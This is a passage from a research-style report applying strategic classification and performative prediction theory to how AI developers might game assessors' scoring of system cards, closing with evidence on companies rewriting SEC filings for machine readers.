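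Each developer's best response now depends on what the others do, so the predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own. Hossain and colleagues prove that exactly one equilibrium exists if the effort needed for a change grows with the square of its size, the harm between any two parties is the same in both directions, and the total harm is convex, meaning that each further increase in manipulation does at least as much harm as the one before. The second condition probably fails for AI developers, because a scandal over a leading company's system card could bring closer checks on the whole industry, whereas one at a small company might not. Without these conditions, there could be one equilibrium in which few developers inflate and another in which nearly all do, and the assessor couldn't tell from the published rule alone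 which to expect.

Rankings create another link between developers. In *Strategic Ranking* (2021), applicants compete for rewards that depend on their rank. They all spend effort, but in equilibrium they finish in the same order as they started. A chart that names providers beside their scores, like the one Mamirov and colleagues published, could set off a similar contest. If ten developers each gained 8 points by rewording their documents, all ten would have spent effort without moving up, and the industry's average would look 8 points better.

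Developers can also learn from each other. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) models parties that imitate their peers, rather than making the usual assumption that they act separately. System cards are public, so rivals can copy any wording that scores well for one company as soon as it appears, which reduces the effort everyone needs to raise their scores.

### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

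The first assumption, that developers know the rule, fits well when the assessor publishes its weights. Unpublished rules can still leak, and outsiders can often infer them from results, as Hardt and colleagues note. But learning a new rule takes time. Milli and colleagues suggest raising a threshold gradually as people learn, and mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations.

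Language models may shorten that period. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compared the advice that commercial models gave people who knew little about the decision rule with the theoretical best response. In five simulated settings, the advice led to levels of improvement and fairness similar to those from the best response. But *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people's manipulation departs substantially from rational choice. A company with a compliance department and its own language models is probably closer to the theoretical best response than a loan applicant is.

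The standard model also assumes that a developer's true quality is fixed, which excludes cases where a developer raises its score by running a new test. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) relaxes this assumption.

The assumption that the assessor knows the costs is more doubtful, and *One-shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) notes that most work in the field relies on it. Experiments can sometimes provide estimates. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) used randomised experiments in Kenya to estimate how costly it was for phone users to change various behaviours. Decision rules that took these costs into account performed substantially better than standard ones. An assessor of AI developers could pay for rewrites of existing system cards and count the points gained per dollar, although this would leave out the legal and reputational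 risks of a misleading card.

Language models are likely to lower the cost of a point, and below a certain cost no pass mark works. In the example, the right mark is 60 + 10/k, where k is the cost of a point. If k is below 0.25 units, the right mark exceeds 100, so even requiring a perfect score would not keep out all the developers who deserve to fail. At 0.1 units, a developer could go from 0 to 100 and still break even. An assessor can avoid this only if some points require evidence that is hard to fake.

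The assessor's task is harder still if it doesn't know how easily each developer can change its documents, and this varies between developers. Suppose an assessor has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is perfect. In ordinary learning, it can find a good rule after about 10 mistakes, because each mistake lets it discard half of the remaining candidates. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) shows that when each party has its own unknown set of possible changes, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules, so in this example it could be about 1,000. This is a worst case, but it can arise even if the assessor sees both the original and the altered features.

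Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, they prove that any type of rule that can be learned without gaming can also be learned with it, if each party has a limited number of possible changes and the learner knows those changes or has a finite list of what they might be. Without a limit on the number of possible changes, even some very simple types of rule become impossible to learn. This matters for documents because a language model can rewrite a page in a practically unlimited number of ways.

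An even bigger mismatch is that these results depend on the assessor finding out the correct verdicts. For example, *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that limit both mistakes and manipulations to a finite number, but they need to know the cost of manipulation and learn the true answer after each decision. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but an assessor may never learn whether a developer's safety practices were adequate, or may learn it only from an accident.

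### A dozen large firms that can negotiate

Most of these models also assume a large population of parties who take the rule as given. But the most advanced AI systems come from perhaps a dozen large firms, all of which can talk to the assessor and to each other.

The guarantees about learning a good rule no longer hold after this change. Under Hardt and colleagues' formula for separable costs, an assessor would need about 400,000 developers with known correct verdicts to be 95% sure of coming within 10 percentage points of the best possible accuracy. The formula gives a cautious upper bound, and real methods would need far fewer, but a dozen firms is still much too small a sample.

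The results about individual incentives still hold. A firm will still compare the cost of gaining a point with its value, and a pass mark high enough to offset gaming will still force borderline honest firms to spend resources on reaching it. Two firms with different costs are enough to show that no single pass mark suits everyone. Average social burden is less meaningful with only a dozen firms, but the assessor can estimate the burden on each firm separately.

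Which side moves first depends on which side adapts faster, as Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write emails to get past it, so the filter moves first, as in the standard model. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, spammers have to anticipate how it will react, so they effectively move first. Similarly, an assessor whose rubric was fixed in regulation for years would move first. If the assessor instead revised its weights every week, developers that publish a system card every few months would move first. This need not be bad for the assessor, since Zrnic and colleagues prove that in one standard setting, where true quality is fixed, both sides prefer the outcome in which the scored parties move first.

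Parties that act together can also steer a rule that adapts quickly. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off in large numbers to trigger higher fares, then logged back on. A dozen AI firms could coordinate much more easily than thousands of drivers, for instance by agreeing on standard wording for a difficult rubric item.

None of these papers models negotiation over the rule, and Hossain and colleagues leave coalitions to future work, but the example suggests what firms would ask for. Suppose the assessor proposes raising the pass mark from 60 to 80 to allow for large developers' low costs. A large developer with an honest score of 62 currently passes without spending anything and would have to spend 9 units to pass. Another with an honest score of 50 currently passes by gaming and would fail. Both have reason to lobby against the change, so united opposition from developers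 would not show that the higher mark was unfair. If the firms expect the assessor to give way rather than fail a major company, the higher mark loses its effect, because the calculation assumes that the assessor sticks to its published rule.

If an inspection could establish a firm's honest score and the assessor accepted the result, the firm at 62 would pay up to 9 units for an inspection. The firm at 50 would pay nothing, because it would fail the inspection too.

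## When a score rewards better practice and when it rewards better writing

The pass-mark model left out developers that gain points by testing more. Whether developers do so depends on the resources that testing and writing require and on which of them the score reflects. Economists studied this problem long before machines graded documents.

### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills on the exam. Earlier models could represent only the supporters' view because they gave the worker a single task. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, several tasks compete for the worker's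 attention, so rewarding one draws effort away from the others.

Take two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first. If the measurement is exact, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

pay rate = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much work on the measured task adds to that difficulty. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 10 and C₂₂ is 2. If the tasks don't affect each other (C₁₂ = 0), the right rate is 10. It falls to 5 if C₁₂ is 1 and to zero if C₁₂ is 2. If work on the measured task makes the unmeasured task easier (C₁₂ = −1), the rate rises to 15.

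The rubric in AI Transparency Atlas gives far more points for finding risks than for mitigating them. If the same safety engineers do both, a developer trying to raise its score will move them from fixing problems to testing and reporting.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that it is sometimes best to offer no incentive pay. In their example, a homeowner wants a building contractor to finish on time, which is easy to check, and to work with care, which isn't. They assume that the job is worthless without care and that the contractor will willingly put in some hours for a fixed fee. Even a small bonus for punctuality would then make the contractor spend all those hours on speed, leaving the homeowner with worthless work.

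This argument would justify abolishing AI developers' scores whenever something essential goes unmeasured, but only if developers would do enough safety work without a score. That is doubtful. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a language-model provider that sells to competing firms. The provider may invest too little in safety because it doesn't capture the full benefit.

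Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could apply this by making a documentation team responsible for the score and keeping the score out of its safety engineers' targets. That would protect the unmeasured work, but it would weaken any pressure from the score to test more.

### Testing at 2 points, drafting at 3

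Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can produce a particular kind of effort. In their model, a developer would divide a fixed budget of effort among several activities, and the assessor would see only the resulting items in the document:

item i = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …)

Here xⱼ is the effort spent on activity j, and αⱼᵢ is how much a unit of that effort contributes to item i. The function fᵢ always increases, possibly with diminishing returns.

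Suppose a unit of effort on testing raises a "safety evaluation" item by 2 points and a unit on drafting raises it by 3. A developer with 10 units can gain 20 points by testing or 30 by drafting. Doubling the item's weight raises those gains to 40 and 60, so drafting still earns more. A more elaborate rule, such as a bonus for high scores, doesn't make testing the better choice either, because drafting reaches any score on the item with a third less effort. If the item's weight is zero, the score gives the developer no reason to do either.

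Suppose the score also includes an item for outside replication, in which another organisation repeats the developer's tests and reports whether it gets the same results. Suppose too that a unit of testing raises this item by 1 point, because thorough tests are easier to reproduce, and that drafting doesn't raise it. The original item keeps a weight of 1.

| Weight on replication | Score from 10 units of testing | Score from 10 units of drafting |
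|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 |

When the weight is above 1, the developer does best by putting all its effort into testing. Testing still earns fewer points per unit of effort on the original item, but it counts twice.

The second item can help even if it can be gamed. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. A unit of effort spent cheating or copying adds 3 points to one piece of work, while a unit spent studying adds 2 points to both. With equal weights of 1, studying earns 4 points and either kind of cheating earns 3. The teacher has to keep the weights fairly balanced, though. If returns don't diminish and the test counts for more than two-thirds of the grade, cheating on it earns the most points.

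Developers might also game the replication item by looking for a lenient replicator. If a unit of effort spent searching adds 2 points to the item, a replication weight between 1 and 2 still makes testing the best choice. If it adds more than 3 points, no pair of weights does, because the developer can match all the points a unit of testing earns with less than a unit of drafting and searching combined. An assessor would therefore need to control who does the replicating, or at least make lenient replicators harder to find.

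Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no rule that rewards higher items can induce the wanted effort if a developer can swap it for a mix of other activities that takes less effort and lowers no item. If no such swap exists, a simple weighted sum of the items can induce it. Finding the swap that takes the least effort is a linear programming problem, and every such problem has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to find weights under which no activity raises the score more per unit of effort than the wanted one. Such weights must exist when no swap takes less effort, so a more complicated formula would gain the assessor nothing.

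However, the theorem is about inducing effort, so a weighted sum that gets developers to test may still rank them poorly. The theorem also assumes that the assessor knows how much each activity adds to each item. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail rules and to parties who don't fully understand the rule or the effects of their own effort.

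*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) and *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) find that repeated assessment can lead those assessed to improve in the long run. The first uses tiers with promotion and relegation. In the testing example, repetition could help if developers could use the same set of tests for two successive models. A unit of testing would then earn 4 points over two system cards, compared with 3 for text that had to be new each time. But developers can also reuse old text, so the assessor would have to require new results for each model.

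### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

Assessors could also misjudge an activity's effects. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule will improve. If good engineers simply tend to contribute more, applicants will contribute more without becoming better engineers. The company's records could show the same correlation between contributing and skill in both cases.

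Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule causes as

improvement = average true quality after people respond − average true quality before

A rule incentivises improvement if this figure is positive, and gaming otherwise. They prove that anyone who could reliably design rules with a positive figure could also work out which variables cause which. For example, the thoroughness of a developer's testing might be linked to the safety of its models. A designer could be asked for a rule that increases safety when developers can change thoroughness effortlessly but any other change would take too much effort to be worthwhile. Such a rule exists if thoroughness causes safety, but not if safety causes thoroughness, in which case a competent designer will report failure. The designer's answer therefore reveals the direction of cause and effect, which generally can't be determined from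 observational data alone.

So an assessor with a thousand old system cards couldn't choose good incentives from correlations in them. Detailed sections on deception might correlate with safer models only because careful companies write more. Miller and colleagues say their theorem doesn't make the problem unsolvable, since experiments can establish causes. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model assumes that the assessor already has this causal knowledge and so knows which kinds of effort are worth inducing.

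Miller and colleagues show that a scoring rule can cause improvement even if it uses only a symptom of quality, so a rubric need not be limited to items that directly cause safety. In their example, a person can change a cause of quality, x, and a symptom of it, z, and the rule rewards only z. Whether quality improves depends on whether changing both together takes less effort than changing z alone. Under the same scoring rule, quality rises by 0.75 units when the interaction term for effort is −0.75 and falls by the same amount when it is +0.75. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) does find advantages in causal features, including a limit on prediction error when conditions change.

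### Giving less weight to what developers can inflate

An assessor may want an accurate ranking more than it wants to change anyone's behaviour. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse that aim on the assumption that all the added effort is gaming. In their model, the score that a document receives is

document score = honest score + w × ability to inflate

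where w is the weight that the assessor puts on the document. If every developer inflated its score by 8 points, the assessor could subtract 8 and lose nothing. The damage comes from differences in ability, because a high score might then reflect either good practice or skilled writers.

In their worked example, honest scores and inflating ability both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. Once the assessor has corrected for average inflation, its mean squared error is

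error = (1 − w)² + w⁴

The first part is the cost of giving too little credit for real differences, and the second is the cost of uneven inflation.

| How the assessor chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the document | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes that nobody will inflate | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps adjusting to new documents until it has no reason to change | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

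An assessor that ignores inflation does no better here than one that ignores the documents. The assessor does best by committing to a weight below 0.68, the value that repeated adjustment would reach. A slightly lower weight barely affects how well the assessor uses the information it has, but it leads developers to inflate their documents less.

The assessor will find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. Once developers have responded to that weight, their documents will be fairly honest, and the assessor will want to raise it to 0.74. Doing so would cut its error to 0.26, but only once and only if developers didn't expect the change. If they did, they would inflate more and the advantage would disappear. Frankel and Kartik add that competition makes commitment harder, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to its rivals. Rival indexes of AI developers could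 face the same pressure.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to several features that an intermediary combines into one score for someone else to act on. To remain correct on average, the best score gives some features less weight than they seem to deserve and others more. An assessor should cut an item's weight further if developers differ more in their ability to inflate it. Other things being equal, the cut is also larger for a more informative item, because its high initial weight gives developers a strong reason to inflate it.

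In Ball's model, the decision-maker is better off seeing only the total score. If a hospital choosing an AI supplier could see the item scores, for example, it would want to restore the full weight of an underweighted item, and developers would then inflate that item more. This result conflicts with the usual argument for publishing item scores. It is also hard to apply to system cards, because they are already public and a determined customer could use them to rebuild the item scores.

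Neither model includes useful effort, which limits the advice. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that their result could reverse if the assessor also wants to induce more effort. In the testing example, both approaches give replication more weight than the drafted section, but they can disagree about how much should depend on the score overall. Developers write more honest documents when the stakes are lower, but they also have less reason to test.

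### The case for scores that developers can game

A rubric can lead a company to find out things about itself. Suppose an item requires the company to report how often a model gives dangerous advice, and the employee drafting the section discovers that nobody has measured it. The company can leave the answer blank, write something vague, make up a figure or test the model. Even if it cares only about the score, testing may be the easiest way to write a good answer.

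Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula allows for this, since the best reward goes up when doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about symptoms of quality. If a symptom is very hard to fake directly, a score based on it alone can produce nearly as much improvement as the best possible score, because people put most of their effort into the underlying cause.

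In the testing example, drafting scores higher than testing on the single item because it earns 3 points per unit of effort. A stricter judge could give credit only for a named method, the number of trials, the results and the limits of the test. If writing a convincing section without test results then took more than 1.5 times as much effort, drafting would earn less than 2 points per unit, and testing would score higher even without a replication item.

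Language models weaken this defence because they make it easy to produce specific-sounding text. Companies still risk getting caught in a false statement, so the defence is strongest where an outsider can check the claim and a lie has consequences. It is weak where a company can satisfy an item by writing "we assess our models for deceptive behaviour", which is true even if the company has done very little assessment.

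Finding a problem is also only part of fixing it. A company that runs a test to fill a gap might publish a bad result and release the model anyway.

### Evidence that could separate the two effects

An assessor can't tell from higher document scores whether a developer's practice or its writing improved, since better testing and better drafting both raise them. Miller and colleagues' definition suggests that the assessor should instead measure how exposure to the score affects the true outcome. That requires a measure of safety that the developer's writers can't influence and a comparison with developers that weren't exposed to the score.

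Suppose an assessor tells a randomly chosen half of a group of developers about a new item on dangerous advice a year before telling the rest. An outside laboratory tests all the developers' models before and after, using questions it keeps private.

| Change over the year | Told early | Told late |
|---|---|---|
| Document score on the item | +12 points | +2 points |
| Dangerous answers, if practice improved | 20% to 14% | 20% to 19% |
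| Dangerous answers, if only the writing improved | 20% to 19% | 20% to 19% |

The early announcement raises document scores by 10 points whether developers improve their practice or only their writing. It also cuts dangerous answers, by 5 percentage points, but only if practice improves.

With only a dozen leading developers, a few unusual companies could distort the result. The assessor could instead randomise topics, telling each developer early about a different half of 20 new items. That gives many more comparisons but is subject to the multitask problem. If outside test results improved by 5 points on the announced topics and worsened by 3 on the others because staff had moved between them, the difference would be 8 points, but the average gain across all topics would be only 1. The assessor would need the previous year's results to notice that the unannounced topics had got worse.

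Another check comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, in which studying helps with both homework and exams but copying answers helps only with homework. A developer that has really improved its work on deception should also do better on related tests that no rubric mentions, which better wording would not help with.

A company's internal records could also help, if an assessor had access to them. Dated test logs would show whether testing increased after the announcement or whether staff merely wrote up old results. Records that the company delayed a release or retrained a model after a bad result would be stronger evidence, because they would show that the test had changed what the company did.

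## Performative prediction: what happens when the scorer is updated on documents written for it

An assessor that scores developers every year will want to update its scorer, and the newest documents are the obvious material to use. But developers wrote those documents for the previous version. After the update they will write for the new one, and the cycle will repeat. Performative prediction is the study of predictive models whose use changes the data they later receive. It covers many rounds of this cycle, whereas strategic classification, in its standard form, covers a single round in which developers choose a best response to a fixed rule.

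*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it causes. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt extended this reasoning to machine learning in 2020.

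### A benchmark that follows the scores

Suppose an assessor grades developers against a benchmark and resets it each year to last year's average score. Developers want to keep up, so they raise their scores to 40 points plus half the benchmark. In general,

next benchmark = 40 + r × current benchmark

where r is the strength of the developers' response, here 0.5. A benchmark that starts at 40 goes to 60, 70 and 75, and gets ever closer to 80. At 80, developers score 40 + 40 = 80, so resetting the benchmark no longer changes it.

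| Response r | Benchmark in the first four years | Where it ends on a 100-point rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40, 48, 49.6, 49.9 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 40, 60, 70, 75 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 40, 72, 97.6, 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 40, 80, 100, 100 | 100 |

The benchmark settles at 40/(1 − r), where r is the response, if the rubric allows a score that high. If the response is 1 or more, the benchmark rises until every developer has full marks. On a 100-point rubric, a response of 0.6 is enough for this to happen, because 40/(1 − 0.6) is 100.

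Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses updates of this form and shows that two of them are enough to predict where the process is heading. In the example, the benchmark rises by 20 points and then by 10, so r is 10/20 = 0.5, and the assessor can predict that the benchmark will settle at 80. The assessor can also stop a runaway benchmark by discounting it. If r is 1 and the assessor sets the benchmark at half of last year's average, the benchmark stays at 40 and scores stay at 80.

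The prediction goes wrong if anything else changes in the meantime. Suppose better safety practices add 5 points in the second update, so that the benchmark scores are 40, 60 and 75. The assessor would calculate a response of 0.75 and a resting place of 120, instead of the true 90, and would conclude that its rubric was about to saturate.

### The framework and its theorem

In the general framework, θ stands for the scorer's settings, such as the weights on rubric items. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of documents and outcomes that the assessor will meet once it uses θ. In the example, θ is the benchmark, and D(θ) puts the average score at 40 + 0.5θ. Performative risk is a scorer's average error on the data that its own use produces:

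PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A scorer is stable if no other scorer has a lower average error on the data that this one produced. Retraining on that data then gives the same scorer back. A scorer is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a scorer's average error on the data that it would itself produce. An assessor can check for stability by retraining on current documents and seeing whether the new scorer has a lower average error on them. Checking for optimality is harder, because current documents generally don't show what developers would write for a different scorer.

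Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

| Symbol | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε (sensitivity) | The most that the data can move when θ changes by one unit | 0.5 |
| β (smoothness) | The most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit | 2 |
| γ (strong convexity) | How fast, at a minimum, that slope steepens as θ moves away from its best value | 2 |

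The slope here is the rate at which the loss changes with θ, and the values of β and γ are those for squared error. If θ changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which shifts the slope by at most εβ and therefore the best setting by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, as the condition requires, each retraining changes the scorer by less than the one before. After k rounds, the distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)^k times its starting value. In the example the ratio is 0.5, and the distance to 80 halves each year, from 40 to 20, 10 and 5.

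Perdomo and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a simulated bank. They started from real credit records and used a formula to shift some of the applicants' features in response to the bank's model. The bank then retrained on the altered records. Its model settled within a few rounds when sensitivity was low, but never settled when sensitivity was high enough. No borrower reacted to the model, so an assessor can't use the simulation to estimate how sensitive real applicants are, let alone AI developers.

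### Why a stable score need not be a good one

Suppose every point above 40 in the benchmark example comes from rewording. The industry then ends up scoring 80 with the same safety practices that once earned 40, and the benchmark matches the average exactly. It would also match if the extra points came from new safety tests.

Hardt is more hopeful about rankings. He proves that retraining, with suitable discounting, recovers the ordering set by a "stable signal", the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, even when that part is small. If each developer's benchmark is its own last score and all respond with the same strength, final scores are proportional to honest scores, the ones developers would have had without a benchmark. But response strengths may differ. Suppose one developer has an honest score of 40 and a response strength of 0.5, and another has an honest score of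 45 and a response strength of 0.2. The first ends at 80 and the second at about 56, so the developer with the worse practices ranks first, and retraining never corrects the order.

A stable scorer can also fall short by the assessor's own measure of error. Perdomo and colleagues used a biased coin to make this point, and *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) recasts the coin as a loan. Applicants have a feature X, which is +1 for half of them and −1 for the other half. The bank predicts that an applicant will repay with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is

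1/2 + μX + εθX

where μ is the feature's real connection with repayment and ε is the effect of the bank's own prediction. For example, a bank that expects a default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Retraining changes θ to μ + εθ, so the stable point is μ/(1 − ε). With squared error, performative risk is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, these are 0.133 and 0.2.

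| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, X = +1 | Actual repayment, X = +1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.2 | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The stable model's predictions come true exactly. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, yet its average error is lower because the exaggeration pushes repayment rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. It harms applicants with X = −1, whose repayment rate falls from 36.7% to 35%, so "optimal" refers only to the bank's error, not to borrowers' welfare. An assessor could steer in a similar way by rewarding formulaic sections. Developers would write more of them, and they would be easier for the software to score consistently.

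The difference in error between the two points is tiny here, but it can be arbitrarily large. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case in which the stable point is the worst point available. Every data point has the value z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, the condition for convergence holds, and each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so it shrinks towards zero. The performative risk is −0.25θ². Starting from θ = 1, each retraining improves the fit to the previous round's data but raises the performative risk, which climbs from −0.25 towards its maximum of 0.

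### Abrupt responses and long memories

The theorem requires responses to change gradually, but pass marks and other cut-offs make them jump. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where students' likelihood of graduating jumps at the predicted risk level that triggers extra help.

A similar jump could make a rubric oscillate. Suppose an assessor awards points for an item only if at most half of developers covered it last year. When the item earns points, every developer covers it, so the assessor drops it as solved. Developers then stop covering it, and the assessor brings it back. The item alternates forever because no stable point exists. If the assessor instead used the average coverage over all past years, that average would approach one half, and the item would still earn points in some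 years and not in others.

Farina and Perdomo prove a much more general result. If an assessor updates its scorer by any method whose average error catches up with that of the best fixed scorer in hindsight, then choosing at random among the successive versions is stable. This means that no single replacement would have had a noticeably lower error, averaged over the versions, on the documents developers wrote in response to them. The proof needs no assumption about how developers respond. It does need many rounds of updates, which is a problem for an annual index, though *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) offers methods that require exponentially fewer. A stable mixture of scorers can still reward empty writing as easily as a single stable scorer can.

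The original framework also assumes that documents depend only on the current scorer. But a developer probably starts from last year's system card, and has little reason to delete a passage that earned points. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets responses depend on past data as well. In one of its examples, memory halves the sensitivity that retraining can withstand, from 1 to 1/2. The benchmark example shows why. If developers score 40 plus half the benchmark plus half their own previous score, the average rises by 40 points a year until it reaches full marks. Without the memory, it would settle at 80.

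Brown and colleagues also consider groups that learn about a new model at different speeds. If half of developers respond to the current benchmark and half to the previous one, the benchmark rises from 40 to 60, 65 and 71 instead of 60, 70 and 75, but it still approaches 80. An assessor could keep its scorer fixed until the slower group catches up. According to Brown and colleagues, waiting leads to a stable outcome in a similar number of rounds, with fewer retrainings.

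### How much an assessor can move developers

All of these results depend on how strongly developers respond, which varies with who is scoring them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure it. A firm's performative power is

P = the largest average change in participants' data that any action open to the firm would cause

Because P is the largest effect, the measured effect of any one action is a lower bound on P. In the earlier example of a randomised early announcement, notice of a rubric item added 10 points to document scores, so the assessor's power over documents would be at least 10 points. Its power over practice could be much smaller or zero.

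Researchers have estimated this kind of power for search engines. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe online experiments in which moving the top result down cut its traffic by as much as 66%. They calculate that Google could influence about 30% of the traffic to a competing shopping service, after allowing for how much of the service's traffic comes from Google and how often it ranks near the top.

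In the 2022 paper's model, a monopoly has the most power because participants will spend up to the full value of the service to satisfy its rule. Two firms offering perfect substitutes have none, since participants can choose whichever firm requires less. A regulator that decides market access would be close to a monopoly, while voluntary ratings would be closer to competition, especially if developers could advertise whichever rating suited them. The paper also proves that a firm's power limits what it can gain by steering participants, so an assessor with little power can do nearly as well by training on current documents.

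### How far this applies to LLM judges

The theorem's condition on the loss fits language models poorly, because their error does not rise smoothly and steadily as their parameters move away from the best values. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this difficulty by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits assessment well because developers respond to the scores they expect. Two judges that would give every document the same score should therefore lead developers to write the same documents, however much the judges' parameters differ.

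A bigger mismatch is that the theory describes an assessor that refits its scorer to minimise error on the latest data, while most assessors rent their judge from an AI company, which replaces it every few months with a model trained mainly for other work. The convergence results therefore apply more naturally to the parts an assessor refits itself, such as item weights, pass marks and benchmarks. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) is closer to practice because it lets the response to a given model vary over time and compares the learner with a moving target.

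Replacing the judge often might help an assessor if the new judge scores wording differently, because drafts selected for high scores from the old judge would lose some of their advantage. Frequent replacement may also keep the process from ever settling. If each round removed 10% of the distance to a stable point, about two-thirds of it would remain after four rounds, and by then the assessor might be using a different judge.

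Successive judges may also have more in common than their release dates suggest. Developers of language models may include published system cards in training data, and a new judge could learn what a good card looks like from cards written to satisfy its predecessors. Hardt analyses a similar loop in language models trained partly on their own output, though he doesn't consider judges. In his model,

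new model = (1 − λ) × independent text + λ × previous model's output

and each round multiplies the distance from the independent text by λ. If 90% of the relevant material came from the loop, a distortion would fall by half in about seven rounds. If λ were 1, it would never fall at all. Developers of language models tend to keep old data, however, and Hardt shows that this slows the correction a great deal. With the same 10% of independent text in each addition to a growing pool, halving the remaining distortion takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

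Retraining a judge on real outcomes would break the loop, but the judge's own decisions affect which outcomes are observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lenders and others who see results only for the cases they accept. Retraining on those cases alone can send retraining in the wrong direction and remove the guarantee of convergence. A regulator that kept a model off the market because of a poor score would never find out whether the model was dangerous. It would learn about its mistakes only from the developers it had passed, so it would not correct a low score it had given for plain writing. The paper's method uses confidence intervals for the missing outcomes to keep retraining within a bounded distance of the true stable point. For AI developers, those intervals would be very wide because serious incidents are few even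 among models that reach the market.

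## What companies did when machines began reading their financial filings

Models of strategic behaviour predict that companies will rewrite their documents once they know how a machine scores them. The closest large-scale test comes from finance. Public companies in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's market regulator, and investment funds use software to read them and decide what to trade. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, studied how companies responded as this software spread. The effect sizes below come from their June 2022 draft, whose abstract nearly matches that of the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2023.

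### Which companies had machine readers

The SEC's online archive logged each request for a filing from January 2003 to June 2017. Cao and colleagues matched these logs to 359,819 filings that 13,763 companies made between 2003 and 2016. They counted a download as a machine download if the same internet address downloaded filings from more than 50 companies that day, or if the logs identified the visitor as a web crawler. By this count, machine downloads in the first week after publication grew from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%.

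The researchers then estimated each filing's expected machine readership from downloads of the same company's filings over the previous four quarters. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure corresponds to nearly six times as many downloads.

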